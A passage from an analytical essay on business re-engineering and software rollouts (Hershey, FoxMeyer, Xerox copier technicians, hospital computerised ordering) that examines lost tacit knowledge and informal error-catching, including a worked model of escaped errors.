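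The recovery supports both explanations. According to Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement and 2000 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2001), the company fixed the remaining faults by Easter, and the same software worked well through the next peak season, when the staff had more than a year's experience with it. Hershey had also opened a distribution centre with 160 dock doors and rebuilt another, more than doubling its shipping capacity in the eastern United States, and it closed six of the overflow sites by the end of the year. Because all of this changed together, nobody can say how much of the 1999 failure came from the software. But the 2000 season shows that the software could handle a Halloween rush once the warehouses and the people were ready.

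Hershey had spent $112 million on the system and related projects by the end of 1999, and expected the total, including repairs, to reach $115 million to $120 million.

### FoxMeyer loses count

FoxMeyer supplied drugs to pharmacies and hospitals and had annual sales of about $5.5 billion. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, it signed a contract in the summer of 1993 for SAP's R/3 software, which it planned to use across its warehouses. In 1998 FoxMeyer's bankruptcy trustee sued SAP for $500 million. The Register's *SAP software "hastened" company's demise* (1998) reported his allegation that SAP told FoxMeyer in 1994 that R/3 could process invoices at only six of its 23 warehouses. He also alleged that the new system could handle 10,000 customer orders a night, against 420,000 under the old one.

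If those figures are right, the replacement had about 2% of the old system's capacity. But they are a plaintiff's figures, and they raise the question of why FoxMeyer carried on after it apparently learned of the limit in 1994. *The FoxMeyer Drugs' Bankruptcy* (Scott, 1999) analyses the case partly as project escalation, in which an organisation keeps committing to a project that is going badly.

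The best evidence of actual damage concerns a different part of the operation. In July 1995 FoxMeyer opened an automated national distribution centre, and it also installed a new system to record the movement of products between its sites. According to FoxMeyer's audited accounts, which its buyer, McKesson, filed in a *Form 8-K/A* (1997), the company then shipped more to some customers than it billed them for, gave others too much credit and could not properly track certain shipments. It discovered the size of the problem only after its financial year ended in March 1996, when it could no longer work out how much it had lost in each quarter. The accounts do not name SAP as the source of the problems.

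These were escaped errors, meaning mistakes that pass every check and reach a customer or the accounts, and customers were unlikely to report them. A pharmacy that receives too little will call the supplier, but one that receives goods without a bill has less reason to call and may not notice. A wholesaler that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will therefore tend to miss the ones that cost it money.

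FoxMeyer took a charge of about $18.5 million for the missing stock and added another $15.5 million to its allowance for unpaid bills, partly because of the billing errors. It could not easily absorb these losses because goods it sold for $100 had cost it about $96. Giving away $100 worth of drugs therefore used up the margin on more than $2,300 of sales.

### Was the software to blame?

The trustee also sued Andersen Consulting, which had installed R/3, for $500 million. According to Tech Monitor, he alleged that FoxMeyer had paid about $30 million, double the original estimate, for an installation that reached fewer than a quarter of its sites. He accused Andersen of using the project to train inexperienced consultants. Andersen called the idea that its work had caused the collapse "preposterous". It said it had delivered an effective system and blamed FoxMeyer's own decisions and a highly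 competitive industry.

The accounts give Andersen's argument some support. The two charges came to $34 million. Even without them and a separate $47 million for items such as closures, redundancies and unprofitable contracts, FoxMeyer would only have broken even for the year. In June 1996 it transferred assets with a book value of $94.7 million to its parent company as a dividend, which reduced its equity by about a quarter.

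From the middle of July, FoxMeyer's suppliers shortened payment terms or demanded money in advance, which took about $100 million out of the business in 45 days, according to its management. Some accepted payment and then refused to release the goods. FoxMeyer finally ran out of cash and filed for bankruptcy protection on 27 August 1996, and McKesson, a rival wholesaler, bought its main assets in November. The company was still trading when it failed, and its sales in the six months to September were slightly higher than a year earlier.

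In January 1997 the parent company sued McKesson and twelve drug manufacturers. FoxMeyer's trustee joined the suit, according to Felsenthal's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a ruling on where the case should be heard. The estate was then seeking money from the software vendor, the installer, a competitor and the suppliers. A trustee's job is to recover what he can for creditors, so the size of the claims is weak evidence of how much each party was to blame.

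Management writers were less careful. Davenport wrote in 1998 that FoxMeyer "argues" its system helped drive it into bankruptcy. Two years later, Markus et al. (2000) stated that failed ERP projects "have been known" to lead to bankruptcy, and cited Davenport's article among their sources. Writers had likewise stated the 70% failure rate for re-engineering with more certainty as they repeated it. A fairer reading is that the new systems cost FoxMeyer tens of millions of dollars and hid the loss for months, when the firm had almost no profit to cover it. They probably hastened its bankruptcy, but the evidence doesn't show that a financially sound FoxMeyer would have failed because of them.

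### Why the new processes were brittle

A brittle process works on expected cases but fails badly on others because it has little slack or room for judgement. Hershey's new process may well have handled an ordinary pallet in an ordinary warehouse. But exceptions, such as chocolate stored in a spare room, were most common in the season when Hershey had the least time to deal with them, which made them dangerous. A test with tidy data and a normal day's orders would not have revealed this problem.

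Running the old and new systems in parallel could have caught FoxMeyer's errors more easily than Hershey's. A firm can calculate the same invoices in both systems and investigate any differences, and a wholesaler can compare what left the warehouse with what it billed. But a firm can ship a box of chocolate only once, so the warehouse has to follow one system's instructions, and the other system's records stop matching what is on the shelves. For work that moves physical goods, a firm has to limit the damage in other ways, such as introducing the new system one site at a time.

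Elf Atochem's North American business had twelve units that shared many customers. An order took four days and seven handoffs, although the work itself took four hours. The company installed the same ERP design in one unit after another. The second unit shipped mostly in bulk and found that the system did not support bulk shipments properly, because the first unit had sent everything in packages. The project team changed the design, and the new version became the standard for later units. "Super users" from the business units helped configure the software and taught their colleagues to use it.

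By 1998 nine of the twelve units were using the system, and the project was ahead of schedule and under budget. Davenport presented Elf Atochem as a model before the project was finished, so his account may be too favorable. Still, the bulk shipping problem is a good example of an exception that the designers missed and the firm caught with little harm.

Hershey had also divided its project into phases, but by function instead of by site. Its general ledger worked in January, but that was very little evidence that the company could ship chocolate in July. FoxMeyer had R/3 in only a few of its warehouses, and the rest presumably kept the old system, but this did not protect it from the faults at its new national centre, which went on for months before anyone measured them. Introducing a system in stages helps only if each stage tests the risky part of the work and somebody checks the results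 before the next one starts.

Customising new software to fit old ways of working can also fail. Birmingham City Council in England replaced its SAP system with one from Oracle in April 2022. It had planned to adopt Oracle's standard processes, but then customised the software to suit its existing ways of working, including the part that matched money received at the bank with the council's records. That part failed, so staff had to match payments by hand, and the council struggled to produce reliable accounts. The cost rose from an initial estimate of about £20 million to more than £100 million.

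In February 2025 the council's external auditor, Grant Thornton, published a critical public interest report on the project. That year the council was preparing to reinstall Oracle in 2026, keeping closer to the standard version. Here too the software was not the only cause of the trouble, since equal-pay claims were a larger part of the council's financial crisis. Birmingham complicates the lesson from Hershey, because a local habit can be essential knowledge in one organization and expensive to preserve in another, and each organization has to find out which applies before the cutover.

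### Good averages with a long tail

ERP systems look much better in studies of many firms than in these cases. In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002), Lorin Hitt, D. J. Wu and Xiaoge Zhou matched American firms' purchases of SAP software with several years of their financial results. Firms that invested in ERP tended to perform better on a wide range of financial measures, and the stock market valued them more highly relative to their assets. Performance and productivity slowed shortly after installation, much as returns fell at the start of projects in the panel studies of re-engineering. The data ended too soon to show the long-run effect.

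Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Jeff Stratman (2007), in *The Impact of Enterprise Systems on Corporate Performance*, examined 186 announcements of ERP installations. They found some evidence that profitability improved, more strongly among early adopters, but no improvement in stock returns. They also found no persistent evidence of harm, which they thought should ease worries caused by well-publicised failures. The limitations of the re-engineering panels also apply here, so neither study proves that the software caused the gains.

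The averages and the disasters are compatible because an average is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Suppose 95 of 100 firms each gain one percentage point in return on assets and the other five each lose ten points. The average gain is almost half a point and the typical firm gains a full point, but five firms are in serious trouble. A study reporting the average and a journalist describing those five firms could both be correct.

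Annual accounts also make some disasters look small. Hershey's comparable sales fell by 2.8% in 1999 and rose by 7.6% in 2000, so they grew by between 4% and 5% over the two years. In a large sample, Hershey's season of undelivered orders would look like an ordinary dip. FoxMeyer would probably drop out of such a sample, like the collapsed and merged firms missing from Ozcelik's list.

A firm deciding whether to install a system gets only one result, so it has to consider the worst case as well as the average. Davenport put the usual cost at a large company at $50 million to more than $500 million. Air Products and Chemicals looked at its competitors' ERP projects and decided that its existing systems were good enough, because paying for a new one might force it to raise prices. Firms that went ahead could still choose how much of the business to put at risk on one day. A fault in Elf Atochem's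 second unit would have disrupted one of twelve units, whereas Hershey's July cutover put all its American orders, shipments and billing at risk as its busiest season was starting.

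## What knowledge did firms lose when they cut experienced staff?

A warehouse worker who remembers which spare room holds the chocolate has a small piece of tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the term, said in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognize a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how. In firms, the term also covers things that workers could explain but have never written down. A redesign team can recover an unrecorded fact, such as where the chocolate is, by asking. A skill is harder to recover and usually leaves the firm with the person who has it.

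Some of the best evidence of how much ordinary work depends on such knowledge comes from the people who repaired Xerox photocopiers.

### Repairing copiers without the manual

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began studying the company's repair technicians in the mid-1980s. He took their training course, went with them to customers' offices and published his findings in *Talking About Machines* (1996). *Balancing Act* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) made the study famous among managers. John Seely Brown was Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid was a historian at the research centre.

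On paper, a customer called the service centre, a technician visited, the machine displayed an error code, and the manual explained what the code meant and what to do. Orr found that technicians succeeded mainly by departing from this procedure. It assumed that all machines of one model behaved alike, but each had its own quirks, depending on its age, its use and the room it stood in. Xerox had designed one model for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times as many, according to Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, a detailed retelling of Orr's work.

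Orr recorded a fault that became harder to diagnose after Xerox improved a circuit board. A short circuit in a nearby part no longer burned the board out, but shut the machine down and produced a misleading code. The manual's instructions for that code were to replace several components, none of which was the faulty part. One technician and a colleague spent four hours on the problem before learning that if they repeatedly ran the machine until it failed, it would sometimes display a second code, and the manual's page for that code led straight to the part. The technician then told the story to his colleagues, who could now recognise the fault.

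Technicians exchanged such stories over breakfast, at lunch and when they collected parts. Some Xerox managers who heard about Orr's study thought it showed how much paid time the technicians wasted talking. Brown and Duguid thought a quick breakfast could be worth hours of training. Patricia Sachs described a similar conflict in a 1995 study of a telephone company. A computer system there split repair jobs into pieces and passed them from worker to worker, which cut out the conversations in which the workers had diagnosed faults together.

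Brown and Duguid (1991) argued in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* that people's actual work usually differs fundamentally from its description in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions. Organisations still rely on those descriptions when they try to improve the work. In *Balancing Act* (2000), Brown and Duguid called the formal arrangement of tasks "process" and how people carry them out in reality "practice". Re-engineers redesigned the process and assumed that the knowledge needed to run it was easy to write down.

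*Practice Cannot be Reduced to Theory* (Clancey, 1995) explains why that assumption often fails. Clancey worked on expert systems at Stanford in the 1970s, when he and his colleagues believed they could transfer knowledge from a computer's memory to a person's. He came to think that a written rule only guides behaviour, and that people must still interpret it in each new situation. He wrote that managers fear anarchy if employees break the rules, but that employees would cause anarchy by obeying them literally.

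Orr studied a group of about a dozen people, in a job where the machines were unusually temperamental, and his study was not about a re-engineering project. It shows what a firm could lose by cutting such people, but not that firms did lose it.

### Writing the knowledge down

Xerox also tested how much of this knowledge it could record. Its researchers first spent several years building an expert system to help technicians diagnose faults. Some technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but of little use, because it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix. According to Whalen and Bobrow's *Communal knowledge sharing* (2011), technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution.

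The researchers replaced it with Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote themselves. Each tip described a problem, its cause and a solution. A local expert helped refine the tip, and then other technicians and engineers accepted or rejected it. The technicians who helped design the system turned down payment for tips because they feared it would encourage quantity over quality. They chose to have their names on their tips instead.

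In the first trial, in France, the designers trained 40 technicians to use Eureka and compared them with 40 similar technicians who did not have it. After two months, the Eureka group spent about 10% less on parts and 10% less time on each repair, and other measures of service did not differ significantly. These figures are approximate because the designers ran the trial themselves and matched the groups instead of assigning people at random, but they are more informative than the estimate in *Balancing Act* that Eureka saved Xerox $100 million.

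The trial roughly measures the benefit of sharing unwritten knowledge between groups that had never met. The effect of losing that knowledge altogether would probably have been larger than 10%, because the technicians without Eureka still had their own experience and could ask their colleagues.

Eureka also shows that a firm still needs its experienced people after it has recorded what they know. Only about a fifth of the French technicians contributed tips, and experienced specialists had to check the tips. New faults kept appearing as Xerox changed its machines and customers found new ways to misuse them. Brand notes that most of what the technicians knew about handling particular customers never entered the database. If Xerox had collected the tips and then dismissed its best technicians, the database would have gone out of date.

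Another Xerox project shows how easily managers could turn a gain from shared knowledge into a reason to cut staff. Orr and Crowfoot argued in *Design by Anecdote* that firms rethinking how people work should first observe the work closely, and they offered a case of their own. A district manager in Colorado had noticed that the man repairing his furnace talked to his colleagues by radio all day, and he wanted radios for his copier technicians. After six months, the technicians said the radios helped them diagnose faults, find parts and train newcomers. Xerox's corporate managers wanted measurable savings, and they reasoned that the company could employ fewer technicians if each was more efficient. They also cut the cost of the radios by reducing their range, which left some technicians unable to reach each other.

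### From redesign to layoffs

The same reasoning affected re-engineering on a much larger scale. In *Hammer-ing Home Reengineering*, a 1995 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, Hammer said that downsizing removes people and leaves the work as it is, while re-engineering removes unnecessary work, after which a firm may need fewer people, "but not necessarily". A firm that redesigns the work first learns from the new design how many people it needs.

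Pacific Bell decided on 10,000 layoffs before it had finished redesigning the work. Davenport thought this premature, and the company's record supports him. Stoddard and colleagues found that its first redesign project, for Centrex orders, started in April 1991 and was still at the pilot stage at the end of 1993. That year the company began a company-wide programme of 80 initiatives, most of them at least as large as the Centrex project. It can hardly have known the staffing needs of all those processes by about 1994, so the 10,000 figure looks more like a budget target than the result of a redesign.

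Art Kleiner, who interviewed re-engineering's founders for strategy+business, thought executives wanted quick results and staff reductions were the easiest to measure. Accounts show wage savings within months but don't show the value of knowing why a machine displays the wrong code. Kleiner added that re-engineering had no theory of good design, so its founders could call indiscriminate cuts immoral but could not show that they would fail.

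Some firms skipped the redesign. *People and Process* describes an executive who told Champy that his company did not know how to re-engineer, so it "just downsized" large departments and expected the remaining staff to figure out how to get the work done. Davenport knew several companies that claimed to be re-engineering but were only laying people off. The executive's plan relied on the tacit knowledge of people who already understood the work, because only they could rebuild it without a design, but his company had just dismissed many of them.

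It is harder to say how many of the decade's layoffs came from re-engineering. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes a rival method of improving work, reports in *the reengineering is coming* that large American firms announced about 600,000 layoffs in 1993, a quarter more than the year before. It says 18 of the 25 biggest cuts were at companies that were re-engineering. That is 72%, close to the 69% of companies that reported a re-engineering initiative to CSC Index. If those figures are comparable, the biggest layoffs were about as likely at firms that were re-engineering as at any other large firm.

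The founders accepted some responsibility in their public apologies. Hammer admitted in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had not been smart enough and had given too little thought to "the human dimension". Champy apologised in the magazine *Across the Board*, and Davenport wrote a cover story for the first issue of *Fast Company* titled "The Fad That Forgot People". Davenport later said he had never imagined that people would lose their jobs because of his ideas. That is hard to reconcile with the 1990 article in which he and Short reported that Ford had eliminated three quarters of the jobs in one department.

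Hammer's regret also came after years of violent language about re-engineering. *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering* (Strassmann, 1994) collects examples, including Hammer's promise to "carry our wounded and shoot the dissenters". A firm that treated objections as resistance was likely to miss those from people who knew why an odd-looking step existed.

### Who left, and what it cost

Paul Strassmann also argued that mass dismissals make a firm lose its best people. When a company cuts many jobs and pays long-serving employees to resign, those who can most easily find work elsewhere are the most likely to leave. Those who stay are afraid to take the initiative. Strassmann offered no figures, and he was promoting a gradual alternative to re-engineering, but his argument about incentives is plausible.

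When firms ask for volunteers to leave, they are more likely to lose general ability than tacit knowledge. Another employer will pay for a good programmer, but not for someone's memory of which customers need their orders early. People whose knowledge is useful only inside one firm therefore have less reason to volunteer. They are at greater risk when managers choose whom to dismiss by looking at job descriptions, because job descriptions don't record what they know.

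Cuts can also stop the remaining staff from learning. Employees absorb this kind of knowledge mainly by working alongside people who already use it, according to *Technology Is Not Enough*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on how firms retain knowledge as people come and go. In *Knowledge and Organization*, Brown and Duguid observed that writers describe knowledge as both "sticky" and "leaky", and argued that the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge cannot fully explain this. Fixes at Xerox were both, usually spreading quickly within a local group but rarely reaching other groups. A firm that dismisses half of such a group may therefore lose more than half of what the group knows, if the remaining members no longer have anyone to compare notes with.

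Company accounts give only indirect evidence of these losses. A 1997 study by Wayne Cascio, Clifford Young and James Morris examined companies in the Standard & Poor's 500 between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut jobs did not earn significantly higher returns than their industry averages, while those that also restructured their assets did better than their industries. The first result could mean that the loss of knowledge cancelled the saving in wages. It could also mean that struggling firms were the ones that cut jobs, or that competitors made the same savings and prices fell. The study weakens the case for layoffs as a way to raise profits, but it cannot show that lost knowledge was the reason they disappointed.

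Critics of re-engineering often treated the loss as obvious. Thommesen (2000), in *The Reengineering Revolution*, a review of a book of critical essays, argued that telling firms to forget what they had learned directly threatened their accumulated experience. Thommesen suggested that the later fashion for "knowledge management", which included databases like Eureka, was partly a reaction to this. The new fashion shows that managers had become worried about knowledge, but not how much their firms had lost.

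### Habits worth losing

Hammer argued in his defence that much inherited practice is obsolete. In his 1990 article he wrote that companies had "enshrined the temporary", for example by still sending foreign accounts to the desk where Mary used to sit. On this view, a redesign team that carefully recorded everything employees did would preserve many pointless practices.

He was right about many cases. *Reengineering Plug Into the Human Factor*, from ATD, an American association for workplace trainers, describes how the card maker Hallmark developed new products through more than 20 handoffs. About 90% of the time, the work was sitting in somebody's in-tray. Hallmark gave the whole job to teams drawn from several departments. The article gives the improvement as a "200 percent reduction in design time", which is impossible, so the size of the gain is unclear. But Hallmark lost no knowledge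 by removing the waiting, because the people who designed the cards were still there.

An example in *Balancing Act* helps show which knowledge a firm can safely lose. Printed forms are usually slightly out of date, so experienced clerks tell customers to skip one box and be sure to tick another, because the tick will alert someone in marketing. Brown and Duguid admired this tacit knowledge, but the clerks need it only because the form is wrong. If the firm corrects the form, it loses nothing by losing the workaround.

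Some of what experienced staff knew concerned flaws in the old process, and that knowledge became worthless when the process was replaced. Ford's clerks were probably skilled at resolving mismatched documents, but Ford had little use for that skill once the mismatches stopped. The Xerox technicians' knowledge of machines and customers would have stayed useful, because both would have been just as difficult under any new procedure. If Mary's French customers had still been writing to the firm, somebody would still have needed to read French, whichever desk received the letters.

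This distinction explains more than the contrast between routine and skilled work does. According to University of Colorado notes on their work, Brown and Duguid argued that re-engineering had few successes in management and in research and development, where work is less linear and its inputs and outputs are harder to define. That is a fair generalisation, but copier repair also looked linear and well defined to Xerox's managers until somebody watched a technician do it. The useful test is whether the problems a person solves will keep occurring after the redesign, and whether anyone left will be able to solve them.

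The test is hard to apply from a distance because the same person often has both sorts of knowledge. A clerk who knows which box to skip may also know which customers always order the wrong part. Even a good new process soon needs people who can adjust it, because forms go out of date as conditions change. Some of these people also catch mistakes outside their own jobs, which makes their value even harder to see.

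Pacific Bell's Centrex redesign did better than the company's layoffs because it kept people who understood the orders and brought them closer together. The design called for one case manager to complete 80% of orders alone, with a team of specialists handling the rest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Case Management and the Integration of Labor* warned that one case manager can take on only so much work, as Mutual Benefit Life had found. Because the planned software was late, Pacific Bell put the specialists in the same room during the trial. The average order took 2.3 days instead of five. The four people on the trial were high performers who had volunteered, so other staff might not have done as well. But one regional manager later estimated that 80% of the productivity gain in his region came from putting people together in teams, and the rest from new technology.

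Before its pilot, each region spent two to four months studying how it already handled orders, then chose the parts of the design that suited it. This was slower than Hammer's approach and was one reason the project missed its deadline, but it let local staff point out what the central design had missed. Several of the 13 people on the central team had no direct knowledge of Centrex orders, because the company wanted them to challenge old habits.

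According to an insider's account in strategy+business, eight employee-led teams at the telephone company GTE visited more than 40 sites and conducted more than 1,000 interviews with the people who carried out each step of its main processes. The teams found that billing staff were spending hours correcting errors that other departments had made when taking orders or updating records. GTE worked on preventing those errors at the source, and correction work in billing fell by 54%. The company could then see that much of the billing staff's skill had gone into repairing a faulty process.

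Interviews work best for knowledge that people can describe, such as where errors come from, and are less reliable for skills that people use without noticing. Orr learned of one such skill by watching a technician look through the bin beside a copier for spoiled copies, which could show that the fault was different from the one the customer had reported.

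## How many mistakes were caught by people who were not assigned to catch them?

Ford could count the clerks who resolved its mismatched documents because that was their job. Firms rarely count the people who catch a mistake in passing, such as a packer who thinks an order looks too large and phones the customer, and accounts of re-engineering seldom mention these checks. The best figures come from hospitals, where researchers have traced drug orders from doctor to patient and recorded who stopped the wrong ones. Many hospitals later replaced paper orders with software, so they also offer evidence of how a redesign can affect such checks.

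### Who stopped the wrong orders

*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) investigated drug errors over six months in 11 units of two Boston teaching hospitals. Nurses working for the study visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. When they found an error, someone from the same profession interviewed the people involved. The researchers promised confidentiality and ruled out disciplinary action. They counted only errors that injured a patient or could have, and found 334.

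| Stage | Errors | Caught in time | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86% of the catches and pharmacists 12%. Nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors, and pharmacists caught the other eight. Pharmacists caught fewer partly because they sometimes lacked the test results and other patient details that would have shown an order to be wrong.

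Errors in giving drugs were almost as common as errors in ordering them, but hardly any of the errors in giving them were caught, because nobody handles a drug after the nurse who gives it. A doctor's order still had to go through several colleagues, who stopped 35 of 50 orders for the wrong dose.

Hammer treated each handoff as a source of delay and error, and the Boston figures partly support him. Copying orders by hand introduced 40 errors, and nobody caught 27 of them. But each handoff also gave another person a chance to read the order, and people later in the process caught 63 of the doctors' errors. A redesign that eliminated the copying but kept the later readers would probably have made patients safer, while eliminating both could easily have done harm.

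Some of these catches came from checks that were part of a nurse's duties, such as comparing a drug with the patient's recorded allergies. Leape and colleagues did not separate assigned checks from unassigned ones, so nurses made at most 86% of the recorded catches informally. But the investigators probably missed some catches, because a nurse who phoned a doctor, got the dose corrected and thought no more about it may have left nothing for them to find.

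The nurses' checks also depended on persistence, because some nurses who questioned an order were rebuffed. The hospitals had procedures for such disputes, but many nurses did not know about them or thought they did not work.

Leape and colleagues measured how much nurses caught, but their study made a strong case for computerised ordering rather than for relying on vigilant nurses. They traced 78% of the errors to seven weaknesses in how the hospitals handled information, and argued that better information systems could improve all seven. Software could show the usual dose, or a patient's allergies, while the doctor was writing the order.

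### Fixed on the spot

Managers often don't know how much their staff correct, and *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) explains why. The researchers watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, of which 166 were obstacles such as missing drugs, broken equipment or absent information, and 28 were errors.

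In 93% of the cases where something blocked their work, the nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. A night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with extra sets for her colleagues. This may have left the other unit short, and whoever supplied the linen did not learn of the problem. Nurses drew attention to the cause in only 7% of cases, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted simply mentioning it to a manager. In one such case, an oncology nurse phoned the manager of another unit about a specialised bed that a new nurse had left behind, and began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

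The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to such failures. Most of those asked found it satisfying to work around an obstacle, and 70% believed their manager expected them to cope alone. One said if she raised a small problem, the manager would tell her to solve it herself. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at these quick fixes.

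Tucker and Edmondson also blamed a policy that Hammer would have approved of. Hospitals had "empowered" nurses by taking managers out of daily work, which left nobody nearby with the time and authority to address problems that began in other departments. These managers hear little about such problems and may reasonably think the process works. If the hospital then replaces its experienced nurses with new ones, the process can start failing even though no procedure has changed.

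Most of this study concerns missing supplies and information. Only about five of the 28 errors were other people's mistakes that a nurse had to correct, such as a patient's diet that the previous shift had entered wrongly. So the study is better evidence of how staff hide faults by repairing them than of how many mistakes they catch.

### Six days in Pittsburgh

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerised ordering, in which doctors enter prescriptions and tests themselves. The whole hospital changed over in six days. In *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) set out to test whether the software had reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals, many of whom needed urgent treatment.

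In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After adjusting for other influences on mortality, the researchers estimated the odds of death at 3.28 times their previous level (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

The new process removed several steps that had saved time. Staff could no longer enter orders for a child who was still on the way, because the child was not yet in the system as a patient. According to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), this delayed important drugs when the child arrived. After a doctor entered an order, a nurse had to activate it and the pharmacy had to process it before the drug was available.

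Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, described the change in an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). A bedside nurse used to go to a dispensing machine and prepare drugs immediately. Under the new system, the doctor first had to enter the order, which could take 10 to 20 clicks for a child in intensive care. While the pharmacist was working on that order, the doctor could not add another, even if the child's condition had changed.

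The redesign also separated people. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter replying to Han and colleagues, lists among the changes that came with the software that the hospital moved dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, and that doctors were further from nurses when they wrote orders. A nurse standing beside the doctor can question a dose as the doctor decides on it, or point out that the child is getting worse.

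Only the last of these losses was clearly an informal check. The others were informal ways of saving time, and taking a drug straight from the machine avoided a formal check by the pharmacist. Delay therefore explains the deaths at least as well as uncaught mistakes do, and it is the explanation Carcillo emphasised. The case still matters for redesign in general, because the hospital had added formal checks while removing unofficial arrangements that urgent care relied on.

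The Hospitalist also mentions a separate study at the same hospital, which found significantly fewer injuries from drugs after the software arrived. Both results could be right, since a process can prevent wrong doses and still deliver the right ones too late. If the hospital had tracked only drug errors, it would have concluded the project was succeeding. Han and colleagues advised hospitals to track deaths as well.

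### The same software in Seattle

The Pittsburgh result comes from a design that cannot establish cause and effect. It also covers only five months after the change, from October to March, when winter illness might have raised the number of deaths, though a comparison with a matching five-month period before the change still showed the increase. The harder objection, from Schneider and colleagues, is that so many things changed at once that nobody can isolate the effect of the software. This matters a great deal to a hospital choosing software but less to the question of redesign, since a redesign normally changes the tools, duties and location of the staff together.

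Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same software in 2003. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared the 13 months before the change with the 13 months after in the hospital's paediatric intensive care unit. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46% overall, and from 9.6% to 6.29% among children transferred from elsewhere. Neither fall was statistically significant. Only 284 of the 2,533 patients were transfers, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed their mortality rates considerably.

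Seattle went second, and its leaders worked with those in Pittsburgh to find out what had gone wrong. Del Beccaro and colleagues describe how Seattle's leaders then prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could enter them faster, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in emergencies, and stressed that doctors and nurses still had to talk face to face. Carcillo had doubted that a hospital would allow such an emergency route, because it might seem to defeat the purpose of the system.

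Seattle's results suggest that a hospital can keep these informal arrangements and still use the software. They don't prove that the arrangements made the difference, because the two hospitals differed in other ways. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, seven experts called the two studies almost impossible to compare (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006).

A later study found that mortality was 20% lower in the 18 months after Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford introduced computerised ordering in 2007, equivalent to 36 fewer deaths (Friedman, 2010). But the hospital had also adjusted its intensive care staffing and introduced rapid response teams, and Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, emphasised that the study had found a correlation. He and his colleagues had also learned from other hospitals. In an interview with Healthcare Innovation, *CPOE and Patient Safety*,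 he said that Pittsburgh's extra deaths all came in the first three months after the cutover.

If he is right, the harm was temporary, which would fit evidence from hospitals that replaced one electronic system with another. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of such changes, describes a large academic health system where reports of medication safety problems among children rose fivefold, then returned to their earlier level after three months. A Medicare data study in the same review found no link between changing systems and safety events.

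Larger reviews show benefits on average. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies of electronic records, a broader category than ordering software, and estimated that the odds of death were 5% to 6% lower with them. Two of the 54 studies, including Han's, found a significant increase in harm. For adults, the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* estimated that medication errors under computerised ordering were 46% of their level with paper.

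These results resemble those for ERP systems, with a modest average gain and a few bad outcomes. But the average hospital that bought ordering software still had nurses reading the orders, so its gains don't show what would happen if a hospital also removed the nurses' checks.

### What two informal checks are worth

An invented example illustrates how much protection informal checks can provide. Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 orders, of which 200 are wrong. A formal check, such as a validation rule in the software, catches 120 of the errors and misses 80. One person who happens to see the orders notices half of those, leaving 40. Another notices half of the rest, and 20 errors escape.

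In general, the number of escaped errors is

N × e × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

where N is the number of orders, e is the share that are wrong, and each c is the share of the remaining errors that one check catches. Here that is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20.

Now suppose that a redesign removes both people from the process because neither had any official part in checking orders.

| Process | Wrong orders | Formal check catches | Informal checks catch | Errors escape |
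|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process, 2% wrong | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| No informal checks, 2% wrong | 200 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| No informal checks, 1.5% wrong | 150 | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| No informal checks, 0.5% wrong | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

Four times as many errors now escape, but the formal check still catches 120, so a manager who watches only that figure will see no change. The figure is even more misleading in the third row, where the new process produces a quarter fewer mistakes and the formal check catches a quarter fewer. That looks like progress, but three times as many errors reach customers as before.

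To get back to 20 escaped errors without the two people, the organisation has to either cut its initial error rate from 2% to 0.5%, or keep the 2% rate and improve the formal check until it catches 90% of errors instead of 60%. The first target is demanding, because a redesign that reduced errors to 46% of their old level, as computerised ordering did in the meta-analysis, would still let about 37 escape.

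### When checks miss the same errors

The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, so each informal check still catches half of the errors that earlier checks missed. Real checks may do better or worse.

If some errors are hard to see, the ones that get past the software will also tend to get past people. If each person catches only a quarter of what remains, 45 errors escape under the old process and 80 escape once both people are removed, which is less than double. In the extreme case, where the two people notice only errors that the software would have caught anyway, removing them lets no additional errors through.

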